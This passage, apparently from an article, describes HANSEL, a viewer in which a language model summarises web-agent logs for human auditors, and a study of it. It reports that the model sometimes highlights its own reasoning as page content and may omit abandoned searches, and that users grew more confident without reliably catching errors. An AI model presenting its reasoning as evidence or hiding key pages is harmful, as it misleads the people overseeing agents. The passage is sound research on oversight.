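Even if the record is trustworthy, somebody has to find the relevant parts, which were only about a quarter of the steps in the 96 sessions that Zhang and colleagues examined. HANSEL, the viewer they released in June 2026, uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages. The model takes the user's request, the agent's answer and the log, and returns a list of pages, each with short pieces of text to highlight.

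The sessions included 497 page visits, and the researchers had marked 211 as evidence. The model selected 227, of which about 182 were right:

precision = 182/227 ≈ 80.2%, recall = 182/211 ≈ 86.3%.

So it included about 45 pages that a reviewer didn't need and missed about 29 that they needed. The missed pages matter more, since a reviewer may never think to look for them.

Of the 532 pieces of highlighted text, 446 (84%) were valid. Some of the invalid pieces were not on the page, because the model had mistaken reasoning for page content. In the boots session, it might highlight "cheapest pair in size 42" as if the shop had written it. A program could catch many of these errors by searching the page listing from that step for the highlighted text.

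HANSEL looks for pages that show how the agent reached its answer, and these may not show whether the answer was right. It instructs the model to leave out abandoned searches and blocked pages. If the agent saw a €69 pair during a search it later abandoned, the summary could omit the most important page in the dispute. An auditor should therefore start with the summary but keep the full log at hand, as the participants in the study could.

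HANSEL re-runs the agent's actions on the live site, so it highlights text on the pages as they are now. A week after the boots purchase, the page might no longer contain "€79" to highlight. HANSEL does not store copies of the pages, and Zhang and colleagues describe no fallback for a site that has changed. When they judged the highlighted text themselves, they counted it as valid if it was in the agent's recorded observation, even if the page had since changed.

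An operator could probably solve this by connecting the viewer to a replay proxy, so that the clicks run on the captured pages. But the user would lose one of HANSEL's most useful features. On the live site, a user who notices that the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city can correct the city and see new results. A capture usually wouldn't contain the results of the corrected search.

The 14-person study also tested whether the viewer helped people find mistakes. Each participant checked eight answers, four of them wrong, and used HANSEL for half of the tasks.

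| | With HANSEL | Without HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right result when the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Right result when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

People worked faster with HANSEL, but the improvement in accuracy was small enough that it could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they still gave a wrong final answer in about a third of cases, so their increased confidence is a concern. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, such as applying a filter, and not whether those steps were correct. They may be even less careful in everyday use, because in the study a researcher was watching and had asked them for correct answers.

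Zhang and colleagues suggest that future viewers could flag uncertain steps or require people to inspect specific evidence before accepting an answer. In the boot example, a viewer could show the full captured list for size 42 and ask the reviewer to pick the cheapest pair before revealing which one the agent bought.
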